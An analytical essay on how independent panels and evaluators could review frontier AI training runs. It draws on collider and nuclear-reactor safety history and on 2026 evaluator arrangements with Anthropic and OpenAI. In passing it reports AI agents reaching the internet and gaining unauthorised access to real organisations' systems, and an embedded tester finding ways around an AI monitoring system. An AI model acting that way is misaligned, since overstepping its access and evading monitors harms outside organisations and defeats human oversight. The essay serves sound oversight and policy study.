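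They considered three disasters. The collider might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state that spread outwards without limit. Or it might produce a dangerous strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks that could convert the ordinary matter it touched into more of itself. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000) found the parameters for black hole production absurdly small. It argued that cosmic rays had already had far better opportunities to trigger a change in empty space. A dangerous strangelet would require four separate conditions, each of which looked unlikely, and the Moon had survived billions of years of cosmic rays without turning into strange matter. The collider started up in 2000 and caused none of these disasters. That outcome doesn't show the four reviewers did their work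 well, because a careless panel that called the collider safe would also have been right.

The panel was fairly independent in some respects. All four members worked at other institutions, so Brookhaven could not dismiss them from their jobs, and they published their reasoning in a leading journal. But the sponsor had chosen them, and some had a stake in the project. Busza led PHOBOS, one of the collider's experiments, and Sandweiss had led an earlier search for strangelets at Brookhaven. Anyone who has spent years preparing an experiment has a strong reason to want the machine switched on, even with no financial interest in it.

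Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticised the panel's view of acceptable risk in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). An early version of the panel's report and a parallel study by physicists at CERN had both suggested that the cosmic-ray evidence was reassuring enough by itself. Kent calculated the expected deaths by multiplying the upper limits on the risk by the world's population, then about six billion. The CERN group's main limit, a chance of one in 50 million, gave 120 deaths, and the Brookhaven panel's most conservative limit gave 60,000. These are upper limits based on the cosmic-ray evidence alone, and the panel had theoretical reasons to think the true risk far lower. Still, nobody would approve an experiment just because its expected death toll was below 60,000. Kent calculated that consistency with ordinary policy on radiation hazards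 would require an annual risk of no more than about one in 10<sup>15</sup>, even without counting the lives of future generations.

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, objected to the process in *Catastrophe* (2004). He did not think scientists could be left to judge the risks of research they wanted done, and he criticised the lack of a serious cost-benefit analysis. He proposed a federal board that would review projects in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid any that put human survival at undue risk.

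The obvious reply is that only such specialists could have judged the question. Very few people understood strangelets, and Jaffe had helped to develop the theory. A panel of complete outsiders would probably have had to ask the same four physicists what to believe. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear power and AI, similarly told NPR that people with the expertise to evaluate AI will probably have come into contact with its developers.

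The reply is a good one about the probability of disaster, but it does not cover how small that probability must be, which Kent could discuss using multiplication and published safety policy. It also does not show that the director should have appointed the panel. A public body could have appointed the same four people, or called them as witnesses before a panel of physicists from other fields, who would have questioned them and written the conclusion. An AI panel could likewise rely on a developer's staff to explain a planned training run without giving them a vote on it.

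### Ways of choosing the members

One alternative to letting the sponsor choose the panel is to ask learned societies, which know who is competent. Japan's nuclear regulator asked several of them to recommend members for its panels on earthquake faults. But a society represents its field, and people in that field may depend on the sponsor for money or jobs. This would be a serious problem in AI, where developers employ many of the leading researchers.

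In commercial arbitration, each side often names one member, and the two members then choose a chair. This assures both sides that somebody on the panel understands their case. But a training run has no natural opposing party, so someone would first have to decide who may represent the public. The two nominees may also vote for their own sides, leaving the chair to decide alone. If each side can instead strike names from a shared list, the panel will have fewer partisans, but it may also lose the experts who know the subject well enough to have taken a position.

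Drawing members by lot from a qualified pool prevents anyone from choosing a panel for its likely verdict. Most disputes are then about who qualifies for the pool. Chance can also produce a lopsided panel. If 8 of 40 qualified experts are sceptical of developers' safety claims, a random panel of five has about a 31 per cent chance of including none of them. Dividing the pool by discipline or outlook and drawing from each part would reduce this problem.

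A public body can make appointments openly and answer for them. Its independence from the developer matters little, however, if the government is determined that the project should go ahead. Governments also have aims besides expertise when they choose members. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), for example, supported both national quotas for the EU's panel of AI experts and public declarations of interest.

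Combining these methods looks better than using any one alone. Learned societies and civil groups could nominate people to a pool, a public body could check their competence and interests, and a lottery could select members from each part of the pool. The developer could object to a member for a stated reason, such as a job with a competitor, but could not simply strike names. Members would serve until the review was over and could be removed only for proven misconduct.

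### Shopping for a lenient reviewer

Letting a developer choose its reviewer can bias the outcome even if every available reviewer is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe plan, and their mistakes are unrelated. A developer assigned one of them at random has a 20 per cent chance of getting a wrongful pass. If it can quietly consult all five and publish the most favourable report, the chance rises to about 67 per cent. Over the years, evaluators would also notice that lenient firms win more contracts.

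In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for regulating frontier AI that would require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months of the rules taking effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A rating and assignment system would prevent what Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". If evaluators were assigned to developers, they couldn't win new business by being lenient. Ratings are harder to get right. A rater can check whether an evaluator had the right skills and followed a sound method, but can't easily score verdicts on catastrophes that may happen once or never. If developers' satisfaction counted towards the rating, evaluators would again have a reason to be lenient.

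Anthropic fell short of this proposal a few months later, since it chose Accenture itself and pays the firm directly. It said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that no settled system for funding independent evaluation yet existed. That's reasonable, and there was no system for assigning evaluators either, but Anthropic could still have picked a firm with which it had no other business.

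Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement as a further defence against auditor shopping, and cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from going easy on a company that might soon offer them a job. But because the field is so small, it would also exclude many of the people who know how the systems work, so it may make more sense to let people give evidence during that period but not vote.

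### Why five reviewers may count as fewer than two

A panel of five doesn't provide five independent checks on the developer's judgement if its members studied the same subject and rely on the same tests, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. For instance, if the standard test for hacking understates every model's ability, all five will underestimate the danger and be reassured by their agreement.

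For numerical estimates the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose n reviewers are equally reliable, so that each estimate has the same error variance, σ². If their errors are unrelated, the variance of their average is σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average becomes σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The number of reviewers with unrelated errors who would be equally precise is therefore

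effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of reviewers is 5/3, or about 1.7, for a panel of five and about 1.8 for a panel of ten. It can't exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case, however many reviewers the panel adds.

An outsider can be more valuable than another specialist, even if the outsider is less reliable. Suppose the panel of five adds someone whose estimates have twice the error variance of the other members' but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. If the panel gives this person suitably less weight, its effective number of independent reviewers rises from 1.7 to about 2.2. A sixth reviewer with the same background as the first five would leave it at about 1.7.

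The formula applies to correlated errors, not to agreement as such. Five competent people may agree because the answer is clear. A panel will rarely know how correlated its members' errors are. The arithmetic is different for yes-or-no verdicts, but shared mistakes weaken those too. Appointing people from different disciplines, with different employers and funders, should make shared mistakes less likely. So should asking members to record their estimates before discussing them, much as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case each read it alone first.

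### Minority reports and declared critics

If the panel issues only a joint conclusion, the decision-maker can't tell whether the members agreed or one of them thought the plan reckless. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another and from those of the company's employees. A panel could do this through minority reports, which matter most when the majority shares a background. By the formula above, four reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6 independent reviewers, so the evidence behind a four-to-one split may be much more evenly balanced than the vote suggests.

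Minority reports let a developer that loses four to one quote the dissenter and claim that the experts are divided. It would help to require dissenters to identify the step in the safety case they dispute and the evidence that would change their minds, because a decision-maker can't check a general statement of concern.

People who have publicly criticised a project are often left off its review panel for the sake of balance. In *Might a Laboratory Experiment Destroy Planet Earth?* (2000), which discussed collider risks, the physicist Francesco Calogero instead proposed that a "blue team" attempt an objective assessment and a "red team" make a genuine effort to prove the experiment dangerous. The German state of Lower Saxony had already recruited well-known critics of nuclear power in the late 1970s to review the planned nuclear centre at Gorleben.

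A critic's declared opinion differs from a financial interest because everyone can allow for it, and the critic usually gains nothing if the project stops. Approval from a known critic is also better evidence of safety than approval from a supporter, who would probably have approved anyway. But someone who believes that no frontier model should ever be trained, or that the risks are imaginary, can't usefully judge whether a particular plan is safe enough. Whoever appoints the panel could ask candidates beforehand what evidence would lead them to approve a plan and what would lead them to reject it. Anyone who can't answer both questions should appear as a witness instead. A single critic with no right to publish a dissent may be worse than none, since the developer can cite the critic's presence as proof that it listened to the other side.

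### Who pays the evaluators

Any panel formed soon would have to recruit from a small field. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Funding has begun to grow quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round.

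METR is funded by donations and, according to its *Featured Research* page, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have given it access to models and free use of them for evaluations, research and engineering. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It has also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with such staff.

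Bak-Coleman objects to the donations too. He traces a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for a philanthropy linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has financed much of AI safety research. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust similar arrangements in the oil or tobacco industry. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) also reports attacks on evaluators for their ties to effective altruism.

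These connections could allow evaluators to be influenced, but they are not evidence that any evaluator has softened a finding. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, revealed a good deal that was embarrassing to OpenAI. The possible biases also point in different directions. Evaluators who depend on developers for access may be too lenient, while funders who fear human extinction may favour evaluators who share that fear. Both are reasons not to draw a whole panel from one network, since its members would probably make similar mistakes.

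A pooled fund would address part of the problem. Developers would pay into it under a fixed rule, and the fund would pay the evaluators assigned to them, so an unfavourable report would not cost an evaluator its next contract. Anthropic says that evaluators' funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and Brundage and colleagues want people to explore alternative payment models urgently. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors in the US, is a partial precedent. It gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and broker-dealers, although companies still pay for their own audits. Developers would still share an interest in low fees and lenient evaluators, so they should not control the fund's board.

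Governments have started with licensing and registration. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws in September, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator who worked on both, pointed out that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Freedman argues for government oversight on the grounds that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". The threat of losing a licence would discourage this if the licensing body checks their work closely enough to notice.

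### The dismissals at OpenAI

Although a developer can't dismiss the members of a properly constituted panel, it can dismiss the employees they depend on for information. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement to CBS News for *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, published on 1 October, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures.

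The researchers gave their own accounts on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In an NPR story carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once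 needed this access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Its research leaders said in the statement, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They did not say what the breach was because, they said, employment matters are generally private. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once. METR declined to comment.

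A later Wall Street Journal investigation, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with that researcher to delete messages automatically. OpenAI dismissed them a week later. Korbak told the newspaper that the company had cited his use of "unsanctioned channels", and the three said they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

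The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages may conceal a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has not described the breach in enough detail for anyone to check it, and the researchers' claim about its motive is an inference from the timing and from their own disputes with the company. They feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but it signed an agreement with METR in November. Employees may still have become more careful about what they tell outsiders. If so, a panel would have trouble detecting it, because people who are afraid to raise a concern don't usually say they are afraid.

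Both accounts point to the need for written rules on contact. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A review panel's rules could name the members staff may speak to and the channels they may use, and could require someone outside the company to examine any alleged leak to the panel before the company fires the employee over it. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes some way towards this. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, the internal designs of its systems. Employees therefore know what they may share, but the exception also keeps METR away from the subject of the OpenAI researchers' concerns, which was new designs that could make models harder to understand and control.

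## What reviewers can see, and how much time they have

The exception for model architectures in Anthropic's agreement with METR is one of many limits that developers place on outside reviewers. Each limit narrows what the reviewers can conclude, because they have to take on trust whatever they couldn't check. A shortage of time has much the same effect, since someone with a week to read a year's records will leave most of them unread.

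### From published documents to live systems

In the earlier example, a developer claims that a single gateway keeps agents off the live internet during a training run. A reviewer who has only the published safety case can look for gaps in the reasoning, such as a failure to consider the separate connection that engineers use for maintenance. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked mostly with this level of access, and they couldn't tell which system the case covered. Because every fact in the document comes from the developer, reviewers in this position can hardly establish that a model is safe, though they may well find that the developer hasn't shown that it is.

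Most outside evaluators have also been able to use the model, but only through an interface, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They send it tasks and study its responses. They may discover that the model would try to get past a gateway, but not whether the gateway would stop it. This kind of access can be quite deep. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside AI companies. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Chains of thought are better evidence of what a model is trying to do than its answers alone, but they don't help evaluators judge how well the network is configured.

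Internal records cover what has already happened. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. New tests through an interface would not have uncovered them. But a reviewer who receives records from a developer can't tell what the developer left out.

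Interviews help with this, because employees know which records exist. An engineer might mention that the team switched the gateway off for a weekend to install software, but might keep quiet if a manager is in the room. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, the evaluator proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reported.

A reviewer with access to the live system can try to send something through the gateway. This is the only direct check that the safeguard in use matches the one in the documents. The result applies only to the configuration on that day and to the attacks the reviewer thought of.

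### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a risk report, Anthropic sets out how much danger it thinks its models pose and why it considers that danger acceptable. METR has reviewed several of these reports, starting in October 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage. For that review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It tried to mark where this non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so that readers would know when they were relying on its word.

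For the next review, published in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version it received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. METR followed a similar procedure in its May review of Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could automate AI research. The DeepMind reviewers had no revised case to examine.

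In these reviews METR was still judging an argument that Anthropic had written, largely on evidence that Anthropic supplied. METR could object if there was too little evidence, because it assessed whether the information for each major claim was adequate. In the updated version of the May review, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the public report. A developer determined to mislead METR could probably have done so undetected under these arrangements, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did.

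### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

In March 2026 METR tried something closer to an inspection. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get around part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found what METR describes as "several novel vulnerabilities". Charnock and colleagues call the exercise the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

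METR has described these weaknesses publicly only in general terms, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were. The lack of detail is reasonable, because instructions for evading a monitor would help attackers and could end up in the training data of the models being monitored. The pilot is strong evidence that access to live systems is worth having, because one person found weaknesses in three weeks that the company's own staff had missed. It's much weaker evidence about Anthropic's monitoring as a whole, because the tester examined only some of the systems and finding several weaknesses doesn't show how many remain.

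METR and Redwood Research had less time at OpenAI. They spent six days at its offices in July and August, investigating how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was also far too much material to read, so they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

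METR stated these limits itself. Its investigators could be fairly sure what an agent had written in a log they read themselves. They were less able to explain why it acted as it did, because without the model they couldn't recreate the situation with one detail changed and see whether the behaviour changed. Without the infrastructure data, they also couldn't fully check OpenAI's account of how far the agents had got. A panel reviewing a development plan might have better access but still have too many records to review, because a developer's agents can produce them faster than any group of people can read them.

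### What the developer would have to agree to

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, covers the terms a developer and its evaluators need to settle. They recommend that evaluators have the same access to systems, people and documents as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer would grant any further request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to give the evaluator. This default is important because outsiders seldom know in advance what they will need. If they had to justify each request, they could ask only for things they already knew about.

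An assessment might take place when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after a particular event, or unannounced at a time the evaluator chooses. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, so that evaluators can follow changes and test whether a repair has worked, with targeted investigations after serious incidents. They accept periodic visits of flexible length as a temporary substitute, but not an equivalent one. A permanent evaluator who works in the building may also hear about a training run while staff are still planning it, whereas a visitor might learn of it months later from a report. Charnock and colleagues don't dwell on this advantage.

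An evaluator could publish nothing, a detailed report, or something in between. The paper recommends publishing a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the scope of the work, the findings and their evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would see the report first and could redact sensitive information under a narrow definition. The evaluator would keep editorial control and indicate whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

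Charnock and colleagues designed their proposal for the risks of AI that a company uses internally, and recommend starting with monitoring, security controls and alignment. They mention checks on promises to slow development only as a possible extension. Still, an evaluator who knows how well a company contains its current agents would have valuable evidence for a panel deciding whether the company should train stronger ones.

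### Reasons for secrecy

Developers worry first about their intellectual property. An evaluator who comes to study monitoring may overhear a conversation about a new training method and later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a rival. Most of this seems reasonable, but supervision is hard to combine with private interviews. A sensible compromise might be to supervise what evaluators copy but not their conversations.

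The second worry is security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors. This is partly a reason to let evaluators in, because a developer doesn't have to send sensitive material anywhere if they work at its offices, on its computers. Evaluators can also take precautions. METR, for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

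Developers may also fear that evaluators will find wrongdoing and that a court will then make the evaluators hand over their notes. The proposed solution is for both sides to agree beforehand on how to publish findings, redact them and respond to legal demands. Such rules would prevent surprises, but a report frank enough to be useful to a review panel will also help someone suing the company. This legal risk is a drawback for the developer but a poor reason to avoid review, because it comes from what the company did, not from the evaluator who noticed it.

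Anthropic invited METR to study whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, and METR did so from mid-August to late October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

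Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The argument is self-serving but plausible, because if a few methods have doubled a company's rate of progress, publishing them would likely help other developers speed up too.

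In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop the acceleration from continuing. Readers therefore know that METR saw no clear obstacle, but they cannot judge the evidence for themselves. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group of experts might have read it differently.

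McCandlish's argument justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, and hence from the public, but not from reviewers. Anthropic did show it to METR. A second team with the same access could check METR's interpretation without anyone publishing a roadmap. Redaction weakens a panel less if it can influence the decision in private than if its only influence comes from persuading the public.

The subject of the review also matters. METR reported that the four developers in its spring pilot had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Evidence about whether agents misbehave seems easier to publish than evidence about how a company trains them faster. A panel judging a planned training run would need both kinds of evidence.

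### The terms agreed since September 2026

In his September essay, Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and wanted them to examine training processes as well as finished models. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI then sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open as the discussions went on.

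The agreement with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October is fairly generous. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the main terms. Employees have to withhold only model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material. Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

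These terms are better than the November report's, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. McCandlish said that report was a separate project from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them, so the report's heavy redactions are not evidence that Anthropic broke the October agreement. But they do show a risk that remains under the new terms. If Anthropic reads "model architecture" broadly, METR may again be unable to publish the most important evidence.

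Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is alone in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. NPR had reported that Accenture's embedded staff would have employee-like access, but in October Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

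OpenAI's November agreements are narrower than Altman's promise to match Anthropic. For example, Apollo Research's assignment covers only four claims, and OpenAI did not claim in response to critics that it had provided employee-like access.

In December, replying to a second essay by Amodei, Mowshowitz wrote that the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He praised both companies for admitting evaluators at all, and blamed the shortfall mainly on their wish to protect intellectual property. The companies' own statements support him on OpenAI. The evidence on Anthropic is more mixed, because one team has received something close to what Amodei described, with the exceptions stated openly, while the company's other evaluators have received much less. The architecture exception also delays review of future training runs, because METR might have to wait until after training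 to infer a new design's effects from the model's behaviour.

### Reviews that finish too late

Developers often give evaluators very little time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release and narrowed its work to fit, but then got only four, according to the disclosure that NPR describes. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said companies could rush evaluators because they "have all the bargaining power". He wanted the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

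More time for review before release would not let reviewers stop a training run that has already finished, however much they saw. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR did not publish its finding that progress had roughly doubled until 5 November, too late for anyone who saw it as a reason to postpone those runs. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

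METR wasn't asked to approve the runs, so it did not fail at its task. But given the dates, a similar assessment could come too late to control training. Even the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend would be too slow by themselves, since more than one run can begin and end between two reports. An embedded evaluator could raise a concern privately much sooner, but this would help only if someone with the power to act listened.

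Reviewers could also start earlier, but then they would be judging a less finished plan. They could prepare by studying the developer's systems before any particular run comes up, which is a good argument for continuous access. This would shorten the review without making it less thorough, because reviewers wouldn't have to spend the first two weeks learning how the monitoring works. If a well-prepared review still takes longer than the developer is willing to wait, only a hold point would keep the run from starting before the review is finished.

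### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long they take to build their systems and how long they take to check them. They argue that a company could do this alone, because the figures would reveal nothing about its models' capabilities and would not in themselves oblige it to slow down. In their view, the limits of science may make it unavoidable that people can't understand some systems, but building systems faster than anyone can check them is a choice.

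If a developer makes an important change every two weeks and reviewers need three weeks to check each one, then in a year the developer makes 26 changes and the reviewers check about 17. The other nine are review debt, which is work the company has used before anyone has finished checking it. If building takes *b* weeks per change and checking takes *c* weeks, the debt grows by 1/*b* − 1/*c* changes per week whenever *b* is less than *c*. The debt may also become harder to clear, because an unchecked model may have helped to build the next one.

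A second team of reviewers would stop this backlog from growing, but each change would still take three weeks to check, and that delay determines whether a finding arrives before a run begins. A developer could hide the delay by publishing only the number of reviews it completes each year.

In the autumn, Anthropic finished training two models during the roughly 11 weeks METR spent gathering data. This gives only a rough idea of how building time compares with checking time, because METR was measuring the pace of the whole research programme, not checking either model, and part of each model's training took place before METR started. Developers would have to agree on what counts as building and checking before anyone could compare their times.

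Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the ratio between the two times does not measure safety. A developer could improve its ratio by checking carelessly, and one with a poor ratio might have thorough reviewers. The ratio also doesn't show whether any of the unchecked changes matter. They also want developers to publish how many decisions they recorded, challenged, changed and stopped. They consider the best indication of control to be how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop became necessary.

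## Advice that the decision-maker may override

A project may go ahead even if reviewers see everything they ask for, finish in time and conclude that the plan isn't safe enough, because the decision-maker often has the right to override them. Their finding can then stop the project only if it persuades the decision-maker, or if the decision-maker would face consequences for overriding it.

### From private advice to refusal of a licence

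Experts have the least power when their advice is private. They report only to the decision-maker, who can reject their conclusion without anyone else learning of it. If the experts publish their advice, opponents, journalists, investors and courts can use it, although the decision-maker still doesn't have to reply. Under a duty to answer, the decision-maker must publish a reasoned response before going ahead. The reasons may be poor, but critics can test them and quote them later if the project goes wrong.

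A hold point ensures that the finding arrives before the step begins, but the finding doesn't have to be favourable.

Stop authority is the power to forbid a defined action, such as starting up a reactor or beginning a training run. A body that can refuse a licence has much the same power, except that a project needing a licence can't begin until the body agrees, while a project subject to a stop authority continues unless somebody acts. A tied vote or an unanswered question therefore also holds back a project that needs a licence.

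Experts often have less power than the body they advise. US officials could have refused to go ahead with either of the nuclear projects described below, but their expert committees could only advise.

### The condition for an override

A decision-maker who is free to reject a finding will go ahead when the expected gain exceeds the political, legal and financial cost of rejecting it. Let B be the benefit of going ahead now instead of following the advice, p the decision-maker's own estimate of the chance of disaster, L the part of the loss that the decision-maker would bear, and C the cost of rejecting the advice. The decision-maker overrides the experts if

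B − pL > C.

As an invented example, suppose B is 100, L is 1,000 and p is 2 per cent, so the expected gain is 80. The penalty for rejecting private advice is 5, so the project goes ahead. If the experts persuade the decision-maker that the chance of disaster is 7 per cent, the gain falls to 30, which is still more than 5. If they persuade nobody but publish their finding, and this raises the penalty to 40, the project also goes ahead, because the gain is still 80. The project stops only if the experts both persuade the decision-maker and publish, because the gain of 30 is then less than the penalty of 40.

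Few officials or executives would calculate like this, but the formula helps explain why alarming findings often have little effect. L is usually much smaller than the total loss. An official who allows an accident that kills thousands may lose only a job, so experts can prove that the harm would be enormous without changing the decision much.

### A fast reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by the head of Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a nuclear plant on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The plant, later known as Fermi 1, was a fast breeder reactor, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it uses. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The decision-maker was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for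 both encouraging a private nuclear industry and protecting the public from its hazards.

The AEC relied on its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time group of outside experts, for safety advice. Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, reports that the committee couldn't rule out that the chain reaction in the Detroit reactor would speed up as the core heated up. In most reactors the reaction slows, which helps to keep it under control. But it had sped up under some conditions in a much smaller experimental breeder in Idaho, whose core partly melted during a two-second test in November 1955.

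The committee gave its conclusion in a letter of 6 June 1956. It knew of no facts or calculations that showed the reactor to be unsafe at the site, but there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could operate there without public hazard. The committee also doubted that experiments would settle the matter before the company wanted to start the reactor. The letter was unanimous but concealed a wide range of opinion. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, told AEC staff that he was about 95 per cent confident on that last point, while some colleagues were only 50 per cent confident.

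By then the company had already chosen 8 August for the groundbreaking ceremony. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the committee's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee. When the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for the whole letter, the AEC sent it with a request for confidentiality, and the Joint Committee returned it rather than accept that condition. The AEC also refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan, and did not release it until October.

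The commissioners voted three to one for the permit on 1 August and issued it three days later. Their staff agreed with the experts that the information was insufficient, but expected the company and the AEC to solve the problems in time. Commissioner Harold Vance argued that waiting for reasonable assurance might "delay a very important program". Murray voted no and asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but his colleagues refused.

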